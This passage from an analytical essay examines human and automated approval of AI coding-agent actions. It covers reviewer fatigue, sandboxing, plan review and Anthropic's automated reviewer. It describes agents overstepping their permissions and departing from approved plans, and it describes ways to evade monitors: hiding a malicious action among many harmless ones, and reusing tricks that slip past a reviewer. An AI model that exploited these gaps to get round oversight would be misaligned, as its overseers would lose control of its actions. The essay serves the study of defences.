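Lowering the threshold therefore sends more of the dangerous actions to the reviewer but leaves less attention for each action. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, the reviewer's capacity is 25, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly among those reviewed. The shares in the second column are invented for illustration.

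| Actions the reviewer sees | Share of dangerous actions among them | Share of dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 25 | 70% | 30% |
| The riskiest 50 | 90% | 22% |
| All 100 | 100% | 44% |

Asking about everything is the worst of these policies. The reviewer sees every dangerous action but approves nearly half of them.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labeled 83 of the actions as needing approval or blocking.

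| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan openly assumes that reviewers tire and did not measure this in people. The result follows from that assumption and from risk scores good enough to sort the actions. If reviewers never tired, asking them to approve every action would be safest.

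It is also not always clear which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among the three sets of labels was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Agreement among human reviewers might be higher or lower.

Results from Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on the model. Their catch rate did fall with the number of prompts, but it started near 17%, not 100%. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, reviewing 100 actions catches 11% of the dangerous ones. Reviewing only the riskiest 50, which include 90% of the dangerous actions, catches 15%. Showing fewer prompts is still better, but about 85% or more of the dangerous actions get through either way. Getting people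 to judge the first few prompts well would help far more than removing the later ones.

In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If 88% of routine actions require approval and the reviewer's capacity is 25, an attack hidden behind 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time. If only 26% require approval, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeds 80% of the time under either policy.

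### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Turan's reviewer tires during a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand their work to agents also gradually lose the skill they need to judge what the agents do, because they get less practice at the work themselves. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more.

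Careless approvals could also make the agents worse, because developers often train AI models on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are correct.

This position paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. Much of that research concerns other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and may not carry over to approving commands. The feedback loop is a hypothesis.

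Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan of many steps while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's study gives the objection some support, since it suggests that users do change how they supervise agents, but it doesn't show that the new way of supervising works.

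### Fewer prompts, and weightier ones

Developers can reduce prompts by restricting where an agent can act. In a sandbox, the agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. It works without asking inside those limits and asks for permission to go beyond them. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

The remaining prompts should also deserve more attention. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action and the sandbox removes only harmless ones, an 84% cut in prompts raises the dangerous share to one in 160. A user would still approve nearly all of them, but refusing the dangerous ones would prevent more harm per prompt.

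A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but it can fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures at the boundaries and along permitted routes out. An agent that has to send code to an outside website can also send the wrong code there. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from ruining the files it is allowed to change.

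Agents can also ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world effects. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

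A company could also relax its approval rules as an agent proves reliable, but showing reliability takes a long record. After 3,000 actions without a harmful one, the true rate of harmful actions could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, and the record is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new kind of task.

### Reviewing whole plans

In plan review, the user makes one decision about the whole plan, before the agent can do any damage, instead of dozens of small decisions along the way. This lets the user see the combined effect of the steps. For example, reading a password file and publishing a file may each be harmless, but a plan to read a password file and then publish it is not.

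The weakness of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who does this has approved only a description of the work. The agent could be required to ask again whenever it departs from the plan, but this works only if the departure is detected.

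Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing finished work in batches, with all the changes from one task shown together. This suits file edits, which are easy to undo, but doesn't help with a message the agent has already sent.

### An automated reviewer

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. The agent can read files and make edits within the project without the reviewer's approval. For most other actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to misjudge an unsafe action as safe. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reasons through them.

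Before the launch, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 17% of this reviewer's blocks would be correct. So many false alarms would annoy a person, but here a false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user again.

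Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

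All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has reasons to want agents to run longer without interruption. It did publish the unflattering 17%, and it brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks on the reviewer, including a set Anthropic never saw. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

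### Rotating reviewers

A company could rotate its reviewers before they tire. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, enforced breaks and shifts, but they don't report testing any of these with coding agents. If fatigue caused the entire decline among Anthropic's testers, bringing in a fresh reviewer every few prompts would keep the catch rate near 17%, and about 83% of the dangerous commands would still get through.

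A new reviewer also needs time to find out what the user wanted. But a reviewer from outside the project doesn't share the incentive of a developer who wants to approve the next step and finish a task by the evening. Mitchell and colleagues make this point when they recommend that whoever approves an agent's output should not benefit from it. The delay could be worth it for a release to customers, but not for ten prompts about one bug.

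### The case for asking a person every time

The best argument for asking users to approve each action is that they know what they meant. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an automated reviewer had let through. In most cases, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the approval prompt can quickly tell whether the action is one they agreed to.

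Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It wrote that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By its own figures, a person would have to catch more than about 83% of dangerous actions to do better than the automated reviewer. Some engineers may reach that rate when they review five important commands a day, but probably few do when they review 200 routine ones.

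Automated review also requires users to trust the reviewer instead of the agent's every action. The reviewer comes from the same company as the agent and is built on a similar model, so the two may share blind spots. As with software that sorts security alerts, attackers could reuse any trick that gets past the reviewer.

A developer can test an automated reviewer on thousands of dangerous commands and fix it for every user at once, which isn't possible with people. Users can therefore base their trust in it on evidence, provided that outsiders run some of the tests.

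In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' review to the automated review would have achieved almost nothing. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed, which would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their refusals had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. The testers didn't know that an automated reviewer was judging the same commands. People who know may look even less closely, as the students in Berlin did when a robot had already marked the circuit boards.

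### Whose check it is

Three parties can stop a dangerous action. The agent's developer decides which actions require approval by default. The employer can change that default for all its staff, or require approval for a particular tool. The user answers the prompt. Each can therefore regard another as the real safeguard. The user may assume that the developer wouldn't let the agent propose anything terrible, the employer may assume that its engineers read what they approve, and the developer may assume that the user takes responsibility by clicking "yes".

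Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, employers and users should share responsibility for oversight, but that it currently falls almost entirely on users. They say AI products come with instructions to double-check results but don't give users the means to do so.

Employers have begun to rely on the developer's automated reviewer. Anthropic reports that its customer Garner Health made the reviewer the default for all 550 employees, and that another customer, Gusto, adopted it because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks altogether. Both decisions look reasonable given how few dangerous commands the testers caught.

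None of this shows diffusion of responsibility, because it doesn't show that anyone approved a command expecting somebody else to stop it. Researchers could test for this by repeating Anthropic's study but telling half of the testers that an automated reviewer also screens every command. If those testers refused fewer of the planted commands, the belief in another safeguard would be the cause. About 310 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the refusal rate from 13.6% to 6.8%, so the original study was large enough to include this comparison.

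*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that deal with other organisations' agents, and identifies risks that no existing party can control. For instance, a user might approve a routine order to a supplier but have no way to see what the supplier's agent does with it. Making someone responsible for such a risk helps only if that person has the power to intervene.

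A company could write down which safeguard is meant to cover each kind of action. For example, the sandbox might stop changes outside the project, the automated reviewer might handle routine commands, and a named engineer might approve every change to the live database. The prompt for a database change should tell the engineer that nobody else will check it.
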